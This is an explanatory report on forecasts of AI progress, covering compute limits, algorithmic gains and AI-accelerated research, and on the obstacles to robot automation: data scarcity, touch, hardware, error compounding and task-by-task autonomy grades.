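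Benchmarks can't show that AI is good at messy work, but that doesn't mean it is bad at it. Sceptics who cite this limit still have to explain why models keep doing better on tests that their developers hadn't seen, such as ARC-AGI-3.

### When computing power stops growing so fast

Toby Ord's main argument for slower progress is its cost. Developers have improved AI largely by spending more on computing power (compute). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Patel argued that this growth can't continue past this decade, because chip production, electricity and eventually the size of the economy will limit it. He therefore expected AGI either within the decade or much later, with a lower chance in each year after 2030.

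Ord adds that reinforcement learning, the newer kind of training, may give less in return for the money. Patel reports that Ord used OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute for an improvement like the step from one GPT generation to the next. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year, a millionfold increase would take nine or ten years. Companies could increase reinforcement learning compute faster than that for a while because it started small, but not indefinitely. The estimate relies on scarce public data and early models, so it is weak evidence about current methods.

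Better algorithms could make up for some of the lost growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress, one of which is that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithms make it three times as effective, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would still triple each year. Capability has tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, and on that scale progress would continue at about two fifths of its former pace (ln 3 / ln 13.5 ≈ 0.42).

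Even that may be too optimistic, because many of the best algorithms seem to help only in very large training runs. The paper illustrates this with an extreme case where capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithm quality and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer uses more compute. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs simply because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

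Events haven't yet tested Ord's argument. By the paper's figures, the world's stock of AI chips was still growing about 3.3-fold a year. But at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion that year, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

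The most detailed case for long timelines came from Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI. In 2025 his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that can be done from home, from which he estimated that automating such work worldwide would be worth roughly $20 trillion a year. If the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia kept growing at its average rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But he expected that growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

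He also doubted that there would be enough computers. He calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations per second, some ten times his estimate for all human brains together. By comparison, all of Nvidia's data centre chips in late 2024 came to about 4 × 10²¹. If AI needs roughly as much computation as a brain to do the same job, the hardware for replacing every remote worker is a long way off. That assumption is uncertain, but Erdil supported it by observing that AI's advantage in speed and cost shrinks as it moves from arithmetic, where it is billions of times faster than people, to tasks in which it has to act over time.

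AGI within a few years would therefore require something to break these trends. The usual candidate is a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so effectively that progress speeds up dramatically while the number of chips hardly changes. Erdil gave this only about a 10% chance over the next decade. He argued that a researcher's job involves more than writing code, and that AI companies need compute to run the experiments that test new ideas. Ramani and Wang illustrate the general problem with a scientist who reads papers and moves fluids between test tubes. Even if AI does all the reading, the lab work still limits how soon the scientist can finish the next paper. Experiments limit AI research in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

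Patel now thinks that AI research suits AI unusually well. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a machine that settles thousands of small conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can test that by running it. Many advances have come from persistently combining known ideas. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the design that language models use, which is built around attention, a mechanism researchers had already identified. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas believes that someone could have built that design two years earlier.

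There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research to some degree. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded, as Patel reports, that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI. This finding is the strongest so far because METR is independent, but the finding covers only tasks with clear goals.

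The companies' own figures are more dramatic and harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this is weak evidence that the code was useful. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. That spending reflects how much the company values the agents rather than what they achieved. The most relevant figure may be from Anthropic's comparison of people's and AI's judgement in research decisions, where its Mythos preview did better in 64% of cases, against 50% for the models of 2025.

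Faster research doesn't have to keep getting faster, though. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would do so with no additional people or chips. In their model, more capable AI makes research more productive, the research produces more efficient algorithms, and these make the next AI more capable. Each link has a strength, and acceleration sustains itself only if the three strengths multiplied together exceed 1:

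return to research × research gain per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure capability with Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research resources had both roughly tripled each year. They set the last factor at 6.5 because the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. One more point of capability must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

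To estimate how close AI is to that threshold, the paper starts in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. The best Claude models have since gained about 16 points, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out at ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Crossing the threshold over the whole period would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. The paper considers even fourfold "very likely to be an overestimate". A METR survey of technical workers found a 1.4- to 2-fold gain, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

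The result is reassuring but fragile. Another estimate in the paper puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% that Anthropic's staff imply but still above METR's numbers. The threshold would rise again if companies' research inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the paper predicts that each further point will bring a larger gain than the last.

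A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop early. For example, if training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, training will still need at least half as much compute as before. Faster progress also need not reach every kind of work, because the acceleration requires only the skills that improve algorithms. According to the paper, an acceleration in such narrow skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then make great progress in mathematics and programming while remaining unreliable at managing a plumbing firm's office.

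### What has changed since 2025

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still doubts the software-only singularity, but less than he did. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives it a 10% to 20% chance within three years, whereas he once gave it about 10% within a decade. His median for full automation is now 2040, roughly five years earlier than his 2025 estimate for remote work. His opponent in that discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Redwood Research's essay falls between them, at just under 30% by the end of 2028, nearly twice its author's previous estimate.

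Arguments about what language models could never do have lost the most force since 2025. The claim that these models cannot solve new and difficult problems is no longer plausible. Erdil's premise that AI research would be about as hard to automate as other remote work also looks weaker, because AI is already doing much of the engineering at Anthropic. He also expected the industry's growth to slow, but that has not happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. Low reliability matters less than it did on tasks where a computer can check the result.

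The arguments about learning on the job and about messy work that is hard to repeat or check have held up better. Limits on compute remain a good reason to expect slower progress around the end of the decade. Whether these obstacles last for years or decades depends increasingly on whether AI can help researchers overcome them. Patel and Erdil agree that today's models learn poorly from experience. Patel expects automated researchers to fix this before 2030, while Erdil thinks they will probably run short of compute and real-world data first.

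## Why is physical work harder to automate than desk work?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, is a common reason for thinking that plumbers' jobs are safer from automation than accountants'. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Our sensory and motor skills draw on about a billion years of experience, while he thought abstract reasoning was probably less than 100,000 years old. On this view, reasoning isn't especially difficult, and people find it hard only because our species has had little time to get good at it.

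How long ago a skill evolved can't fully explain how hard it is to automate. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) points out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving well meet both conditions, but communicating well fails the second because it gives an animal little advantage when the rest of its species is bad at it.

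Evolution can't have stored these skills directly in our genes. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. He concludes that evolution improved the brain's structure, how it learns, and the eyes and other organs that support it. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data. So where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms for that task.

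This would also explain why the paradox surprises us. We assume that picking up a cup is easy because nearly every adult can do it, whereas a few people are vastly better at mathematics than the rest. Erdil thinks small differences in ability between people are a sign that evolution has heavily optimised a skill. He therefore expects AI to automate a task sooner if the best people are much better at it than the typical person with equal training. He listed mathematics, AI research, software, novels and parts of senior management as early candidates for automation, and car repair, plumbing and surgery among the late ones. He doesn't put teachers and pharmacists in the late group, although they also work in person, because their jobs need less dexterity.

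AI's progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 fits this prediction. But these fields also have plenty of training data and answers that a computer can check, so we can't tell from this progress whether evolution is the reason.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Most of the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the two kinds of difficulty seem to be opposites.

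Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives people false comfort about robots. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a task machines couldn't do. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that researchers had mostly worked out before Moravec published his book.

The objection about selection is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a general law. It matters less when comparing plumbing with bookkeeping, because customers pay for both whether or not AI researchers find them interesting. The example of vision is a bigger problem for the paradox. Sight is a very old and useful skill, yet AI improved at it within a few years once enough data and computing power were available. We therefore have to look at the particular obstacles to automating physical work to judge how long it will resist automation.

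### The shortage of robot data

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox mainly to a shortage of data. The company, which builds robot foundation models, points out that nobody writes online about how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. A language model therefore wouldn't learn how to scrub even from reading the whole internet.

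Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to measure the shortage of robot training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a modern vision-language model. Robots need recordings that combine video with the commands sent to their motors, and the largest such collection he knew of contained about one year of data. People had made it by teleoperation, controlling robots remotely, in a little under a year. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he adds that eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight more hours of data.

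This calculation illustrates the problem well but is a poor forecast, because a company can use more robots. If 100,000 robots each recorded eight hours a day, they would collect 100,000 years of data, or about 880 million hours, in three years. At $20 an hour, the operators' wages would come to about $18 billion. The company would also have to pay for the robots and their repairs, and find enough different objects, rooms and tasks for them to practise on. The roboticist Chris Paxton argues in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* that larger fleets, simulation and videos of people could together supply enough data.

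It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, prefers to compare robot data with the datasets used for multimodal training, which combine text with images or video. He estimates that those datasets are 10 to 100 times larger. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that closing this gap would take roughly a million hours of robot data.

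Eric Jang, another roboticist, used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, Jang (2026) explains that he changed his mind because robots can learn general skills from other kinds of recording, then learn to control a particular body from a small amount of data collected on it. The largest source is "egocentric" video, filmed from the viewpoint of a person at work. Another is hand-held grippers, which record their own movements while people use them to do tasks. Neither source requires a robot. Jang gives only rough orders of magnitude for the amounts of data that robotics companies use, so the table shows ranges.

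| Data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a vision-language model (Goldberg) | About 880 million | 100,000 |
| Egocentric video (Jang) | 1 to 9 million | 110 to 1,000 |
| Hand-held grippers (Jang) | 100,000 to 900,000 | 11 to 100 |
| Teleoperated robots (Jang) | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Demonstrations on the specific robot (Jang) | 1 to 9 | Under 0.01 |

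Even the video in this table is at most about a hundredth of Goldberg's target, so Jang's case depends on robots needing much less data than Goldberg assumes. The internet has far more video. Goldberg counts 35,000 years of it on YouTube, which may be too low, since Wing VC reports that users add about that much every year. But Goldberg objects that software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images.

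Several experiments support Jang. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes two. In one, called EgoScale, prediction errors fell steadily as researchers increased the amount of human video to more than 20,000 hours. In the other, human recordings could be more useful than the same number of hours of robot recordings. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a smaller experiment in which two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data worked better than three hours of robot data. But it also cites another in which too high a proportion of human data made the robot perform worse, so some robot data is still necessary.

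A more careful test gave mixed results. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the error in predicting where the wrist would move fell by about a fifth, but the errors for fingertips and wrist rotation didn't fall consistently. In a simulated kitchen, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so chance could explain some of the difference.

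Yuan and colleagues suspect that the fingers improved less because human and robot hands are too different and because software tracks human hands imprecisely. By contrast, *EgoScale* (2026), which used over ten times as much video, reports consistent gains with robot hands that have many joints. More video may eventually help with fingers too, but for now there is better evidence that it teaches a robot where to put its hand than what to do with its fingers.

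### Touch and contact

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, thinks that video leaves out what fingers need most, the sense of touch. His essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She can still see the match and move her fingers, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

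The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, others to skin stretch or to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force.

Touch helps people judge how hard to grip an object. A robot that holds a glass between two fingers must press hard enough for friction to support the weight. If the glass weighs *W* and the coefficient of friction is *μ*, each finger must press with a force of at least *W*/(2*μ*). A 200-gram glass weighs about 2 newtons. If *μ* is 0.5 when the glass is dry, 2 newtons per finger is enough. If water reduces *μ* to 0.2, each finger must press with 5 newtons, but pressing too hard may break the glass. A camera shows where the glass is but doesn't measure *μ*, whereas a person feels the glass start to slip and grips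 harder.

Contact is also the main reason simulation hasn't solved the data problem. Goldberg notes that robots can learn to fly, walk and even do backflips in simulation. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on small changes in the shape of soft materials and on friction caused by microscopic roughness, both of which are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a robot may learn the wrong movement even from a simulation that looks realistic.

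Brooks thinks the industry has drawn the wrong lesson from AI's earlier successes. Neural networks learned to recognise speech and images from huge amounts of data, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures in a form that preserved what people need. Nobody has done this for touch, which we have no standard way to record, store or play back. He therefore thinks Tesla and Figure, which plan to train humanoid robots largely on video of people, are collecting the wrong data.

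One of Brooks's readers objected that a machine could use infrared, ultrasound, temperature or motion sensors instead of human senses. Brooks answered that he did not object to such sensors and was arguing only that ordinary colour cameras would not be enough. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Someone without touch can't, for instance, reach into a bag and find the right object without looking.

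A third reader observed that sceptics once said much the same about language, but language models became fluent without any experience of the things words refer to. This is a good reason not to assume that machines must learn as people do. But language models could learn from the internet, and the same reader acknowledged that no comparable body of data exists for dexterity.

Researchers who favour learning from data mostly agree that robots need more than cameras. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports on a public debate in 2025 about whether data would "solve" robotics. Russ Tedrake argued that data was critical, but he also called for sensors that capture force and touch. Daniela Rus, on the same side, already records fingertip pressure, muscle activity and eye movements while volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids. Their opponents, including Leslie Kaelbling,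 wanted robots to rely more on mathematical models of the physical world, because a system that has learned only from examples may work for a while and then suddenly fail.

Brooks is probably right that today's videos leave out information that people depend on, but robots may not need all of it. Physical Intelligence's robots have turned a key in a lock and made a peanut butter sandwich with simple grippers that are far less sensitive than a human hand. They did not succeed consistently, but a year earlier many people would have doubted that they could do it at all.

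### Weight, power and wear

Unlike a chatbot, a full-size walking robot can fall on someone, and Brooks warns that such falls are dangerous. The robot keeps its balance by using powerful motors to correct each wobble. If it falls anyway, those motors can swing its metal legs very fast into whatever is nearby.

Small humanoids are much safer than large ones, but that doesn't mean large ones will soon be safe. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight (2³), and Brooks expects the energy needed to balance it to increase at least as much. The larger robot also falls from twice the height, so a fall releases about 16 times as much energy. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size robot while it walks, which would prevent it from helping an elderly person out of bed.

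Factories can avoid the problem by keeping people and robots apart. A commenter who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, told Brooks that this was already normal for industrial robots. The commenter thought a humanoid could be safe enough to work beside people within 24 months, but Brooks was skeptical. He also considers wheeled robots inherently safer because they don't fall over when they lose power. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial interest but doesn't change the physics. Wheeled robots are less useful on stairs, which are common in the houses where plumbers work.

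Power is a more ordinary difficulty. According to Futurism, Digit runs for at most 90 minutes and takes nine minutes to recharge fully. It normally works for only 30 minutes and keeps the other hour in reserve so that it doesn't stop in the middle of a task. If a partial charge takes proportionally less time, the robot would need three minutes of charging for each half hour of work, and could still work about 90% of the time. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* mentions a Chinese humanoid, Walker S2, that changes its own battery. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* explains that more powerful batteries are more likely to overheat, while the safer kinds store less energy. Short battery life is mostly a matter of cost in a factory with chargers nearby, but it would be harder to manage on a building site.

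Robots also wear out. Brooks says that nobody has yet built jointed robot fingers that are strong, robust and durable enough for real industrial use. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual way of learning by trial and error often works very well in simulation but makes real robots move jerkily and can break them. Someone then has to repair the robot, whereas a company can restart a crashed program in seconds at almost no cost.

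Robots also can't become cheaper in the way computers did. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology blogger, quotes Brooks's view that a machine still has to be big enough to lift what people want lifted. Brooks guesses that robots might be four times larger than necessary, which would allow their price to fall to about a quarter, whereas the price of computing power has fallen by that factor many times over.

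A robot's onboard computer also limits which AI models it can use. Chatbot companies can train the best model they can afford and then find the hardware to run it. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that robot makers must first work out what a robot can run and then build a model that fits. A robot can send less urgent decisions, such as which room to clean first, to a data centre, but it has to react to a slipping glass using its own computer because it can't wait for a reply.

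### How small errors add up

Physical jobs often take many steps, and a robot that rarely fails at any one step may still often fail to finish the job. Suppose replacing a tap takes 100 steps, the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the job. The robot will finish the job 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. If it succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time, it will finish about 90% of jobs. To finish 99% of them, it needs to succeed at each step 99.99% of the time.

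These figures assume that the robot can't correct its mistakes. If it fails at 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those failures, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting harm, and it again finishes about 90% of jobs. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as making one-tenth as many mistakes. In the 2025 debate, Tedrake described a robot that had learned to core and slice apples. MIT CSAIL reports that as his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers once had to program by hand.

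Mistakes in desk work are often easier to undo than mistakes in physical work. If an AI agent spoils a copy of a program, it can delete the copy and start again. If a robot plumber cuts a pipe in the wrong place, it has to try again with a shorter pipe and water on the floor. It can't practise reliably on a simulated pipe either, because simulations don't model physical contact accurately.

There are exceptions on both sides. A payment sent to the wrong person may be gone for good, while a dropped parcel is usually fine. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has machines that sort parcels on their own, except that a person helps when they drop one, which happens a few times an hour. Customers will pay for robots that make such harmless mistakes, so the company has collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. Goldberg thinks the best way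 to close the data gap is to start robots on narrow jobs like this, using conventional engineering where learning isn't yet reliable enough, and to use the data from each job to help them learn the next. Waymo's self-driving taxis collect data in a similar way.

It is much harder to start like this in a home or a hospital, where mistakes can hurt people and no two rooms are alike. Brooks has a pessimistic rule of thumb, reported by Wladawsky-Berger, that a robot technology needs at least ten years of work after a successful laboratory demonstration to succeed 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine. The 99.99% that our tap-fitting robot needs would then take at least 20 years. Brooks bases the rule on his long experience rather than a systematic study, and he formed it mostly before robots could learn from large amounts of shared data.

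### Bodies or brains?

Roboticists disagree about whether today's robots mainly lack good bodies or good AI to control them. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, is a simple way to test this. If the person can do a task that the AI can't, the robot's body is good enough for that task and the AI needs to improve. If the person fails too, better AI alone may not help.

Many demonstrations support Cotra's suspicion that robots' bodies can already do more than their AI can make them do. The company 1X advertised its humanoid Neo as ready for the home, but a person standing to one side was steering it, according to the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*. An executive at a company that makes robot cameras says in the same article that most humanoids the public sees are either controlled remotely or following fixed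 routines.

The test is less reliable when the person fails, because the controls may be at fault. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of the controls' weaknesses. Operators can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch, can do little with the fingers except open and close them, and work to a precision of about 1 to 3 centimetres. An AI connected directly to good sensors might do better. So many videos show robots folding towels because these weaknesses matter little for that task. Even if a person can make a robot do something once, its hands may not last a year of doing it every day.

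Physical Intelligence has run a more direct comparison, using the same robots with different AI. It tested them on everyday tasks that Holson had proposed, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, and collected under nine hours of new data for most of them. Its own robot foundation model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A standard vision-language model failed at every task, even though it had the new data, because it had no earlier training on robots. Since the robots were the same, the whole improvement came from better AI. Physical Intelligence ran the test itself, but it didn't choose the tasks or their difficulty.

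But the robots could not have completed two of the hardest challenges, whatever AI controlled them. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules didn't allow. *EgoScale*, though optimistic about human video, also lists robot hands' limited abilities among the remaining obstacles.

Whether robots need better hardware as well as better AI therefore depends on the task. For folding laundry or clearing a table, better AI would probably be enough. Turning a shirt sleeve the right way out, or tightening a nut by feel behind a sink, will probably need better hands and sensors too. Robots could improve more suddenly at the first kind of task, because a company can send better AI overnight to every robot it has sold, but it would have to design, manufacture and fit new hands.

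## What can robots do today without a human operator?

Most of what the public sees of robots comes from videos that their makers chose to release. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews the evidence on 14 tasks to find out what robots can do beyond such videos. The paper counts a robot as autonomous only if the robot can perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. This excludes the large majority of industrial robots, which repeat a scripted routine or follow an operator. For each task, the paper assesses the best-performing robot, whether an arm, drone, wheeled robot or humanoid.

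They looked at how often the robot succeeds, how fast it is compared with a person, what it costs, and whether it shows transfer, the ability to handle objects, places or tasks absent from its training. They gave each task one of five grades. At the early research stage, robots have managed only fragments of the task. A task has "significant limits in lab" when robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. It is "validated in lab" when they have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability in a controlled setting. Pilot deployment means real use in a small area or a narrow role. Production deployment means commercial use that has proved its economic value and meets the safety and quality standards of its field.

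| Task | Grade in February 2026 | What the best robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production | Warehouse arms handled thousands of kinds of item |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Production | Submersibles inspected pipes and cables without divers |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Wheelchairs took airport passengers between floors, perhaps on fixed routes |
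| Deliver food | Pilot | Wheeled robots and drones served small zones in a few cities |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A humanoid worked for an hour at a quarter of human speed |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Robots folded towels commercially and mixed clothes in tests |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | A robot made beds and put clothes away, often not at the first try |
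| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Robots filled easily reached ports, but nobody tried a cramped case |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | Robots turned keys and put earphones in their case |
| Water plants | Significant limits | A humanoid poured water, some of it on the leaves and the floor |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots loaded dishwashers or wiped counters, but none did the whole job |
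| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | Robots carried a bag, but none took it out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot held planks while a person drove the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots grilled meat and made a sandwich, but no pasta dish or salad |

These grades are judgements based on papers, company videos and interviews, and some tasks are defined more strictly than others. Cooking, for example, includes learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. Even so, robots are clearly better at navigation than at handling objects. All three navigation tasks reached the top two grades, but only one of the eleven handling tasks did. Handling requires more precision, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

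### Four tasks in detail

The handling task that robots do commercially is warehouse picking. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm fixed in one place, takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments, and it has to grip a bag of sweets more gently than a book. It moves at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't manage an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%, but this is an estimate rather than a published measurement. Vulcan handles unfamiliar products, but it always does the same job in the same place, and Amazon keeps people out of its work area. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads cardboard boxes, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the container first.

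Folding is harder because cloth changes shape. The robotics company DYNA ran its robot for 24 hours without human help, and it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, at a reported 60% of human speed. That speed looks generous, because the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which would mean that a person needs a full minute to fold one. In commercial use, DYNA's system folded over 200,000 towels in three months for ten clients, with a 99% quality acceptance rate, so it is useful for uniform items.

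A family's laundry is less uniform. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, and someone has to button the shirts beforehand. Its robots take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans, and about twenty times for an inside-out T-shirt. But folding laundry is one of the few tasks with good evidence that a robot's skills transfer to new objects and places. One of the company's models folded 50 items it had never encountered, in a home that was also new to it.

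Physical Intelligence's robot has unlocked a lockbox and a door with a key, but nobody has shown it opening any other lock. The robot took about five times as long as a person, and it succeeded in roughly half its attempts across the whole set of household challenges. In the videos, it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had trained on those particular locks.

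The result still surprised Benjie Holson, who designed the challenges. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he expected the key and the peanut butter to require force sensing and "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. The robots had no force sensors. A camera may be enough for a familiar lock because the same movements work every time.

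Other precise tasks also take many demonstrations to learn. Google DeepMind's robot trained on 2,000 demonstrations of lacing a shoe in an easy arrangement and succeeded 70% of the time. With messy laces, it trained on 3,000 demonstrations and succeeded 40% of the time.

Robots are furthest from success at assembling flat-pack furniture. To succeed, a robot must build a piece it has never trained on, comparable to an IKEA dressing table, in at most four times the average person's time. The closest attempt is a robot at Berkeley that picks up planks and holds them in position. It can handle only one type of plank, a person drives all the screws, and the researchers fitted special handles to the last plank, probably because the robot couldn't grasp it otherwise. No robot has tried the whole job, so there is no success rate or speed to report.

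### Why transfer matters more than speed

Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but working longer hours makes up for part of this. A robot that runs for 20 hours a day does as much as a person in an eight-hour shift if it takes 2.5 times as long per task. The humanoid that sorted packages took about four times as long, so in 20 hours it would do five hours of human work, and a warehouse would need 1.6 of them to replace one worker's shift. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of the robots. Speed matters less at home, because the owner can go out while the robot folds the laundry.

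Money can't make up for a lack of transfer in the same way. Ten robots trained to open one lock are no better than one robot at opening a different lock. Someone has to record new demonstrations whenever the job changes, and if the job never changes, a conventional machine built for it will usually do better. A factory can arrange its equipment around a robot and keep it in place, but homes change as people buy new pans and move the furniture, and building sites change every day.

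A buyer can't assume that a robot model with a high score on familiar tasks will manage unfamiliar ones, as two experiments in simulation show. Both use LIBERO, a set of kitchen tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a plate on a stove. MolmoAct, a robot foundation model, succeeds at 86% of the standard tasks, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) gave it three new tasks in the same kitchens, and it couldn't complete any of them. The other experiment changed the objects' positions and the instructions in 30 tasks. Two well-known robot models, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero, and the best one, π0.5, averaged 13%, as the CaP-X project reports in *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*.

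More varied training seems to help. Physical Intelligence trained its bedroom-tidying model on data from around 104 homes. In homes it hadn't seen, the model did almost as well as a version trained in those homes. But tidying is a forgiving job, because a pillow can lie slightly crooked and the robot can try again.

### How a robot foundation model learns a job

The most common kind of robot foundation model is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data how images and words relate. It can recognise a sponge and describe roughly what it is for, but it hasn't been trained to move a robot arm.

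Next, they train it on recordings of robots, most of which people made by teleoperation. Each moment in a recording pairs the camera images and the robot's task with the command the robot received. For an arm with a gripper, this command is often seven numbers: three for the direction of movement, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. The model predicts these numbers, and training adjusts its weights to bring the predictions closer to the recorded command. Google introduced the method in 2023 with RT-2, which learned from 130,000 demonstrations. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a model that learned from about 20,000 hours of recordings of nine types of two-armed robot.

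At this stage, the model can usually attempt many tasks but do few of them well, so developers adapt it with more recordings of the job they want done. For the 20,000-hour model, they used 130 recordings per task and tested 100 tasks on each of three robots, or 13,000 recordings per robot. This step largely explains why transfer is so expensive. If the model can't handle a new object or room, a person has to steer the robot through the task again, dozens or hundreds of times.

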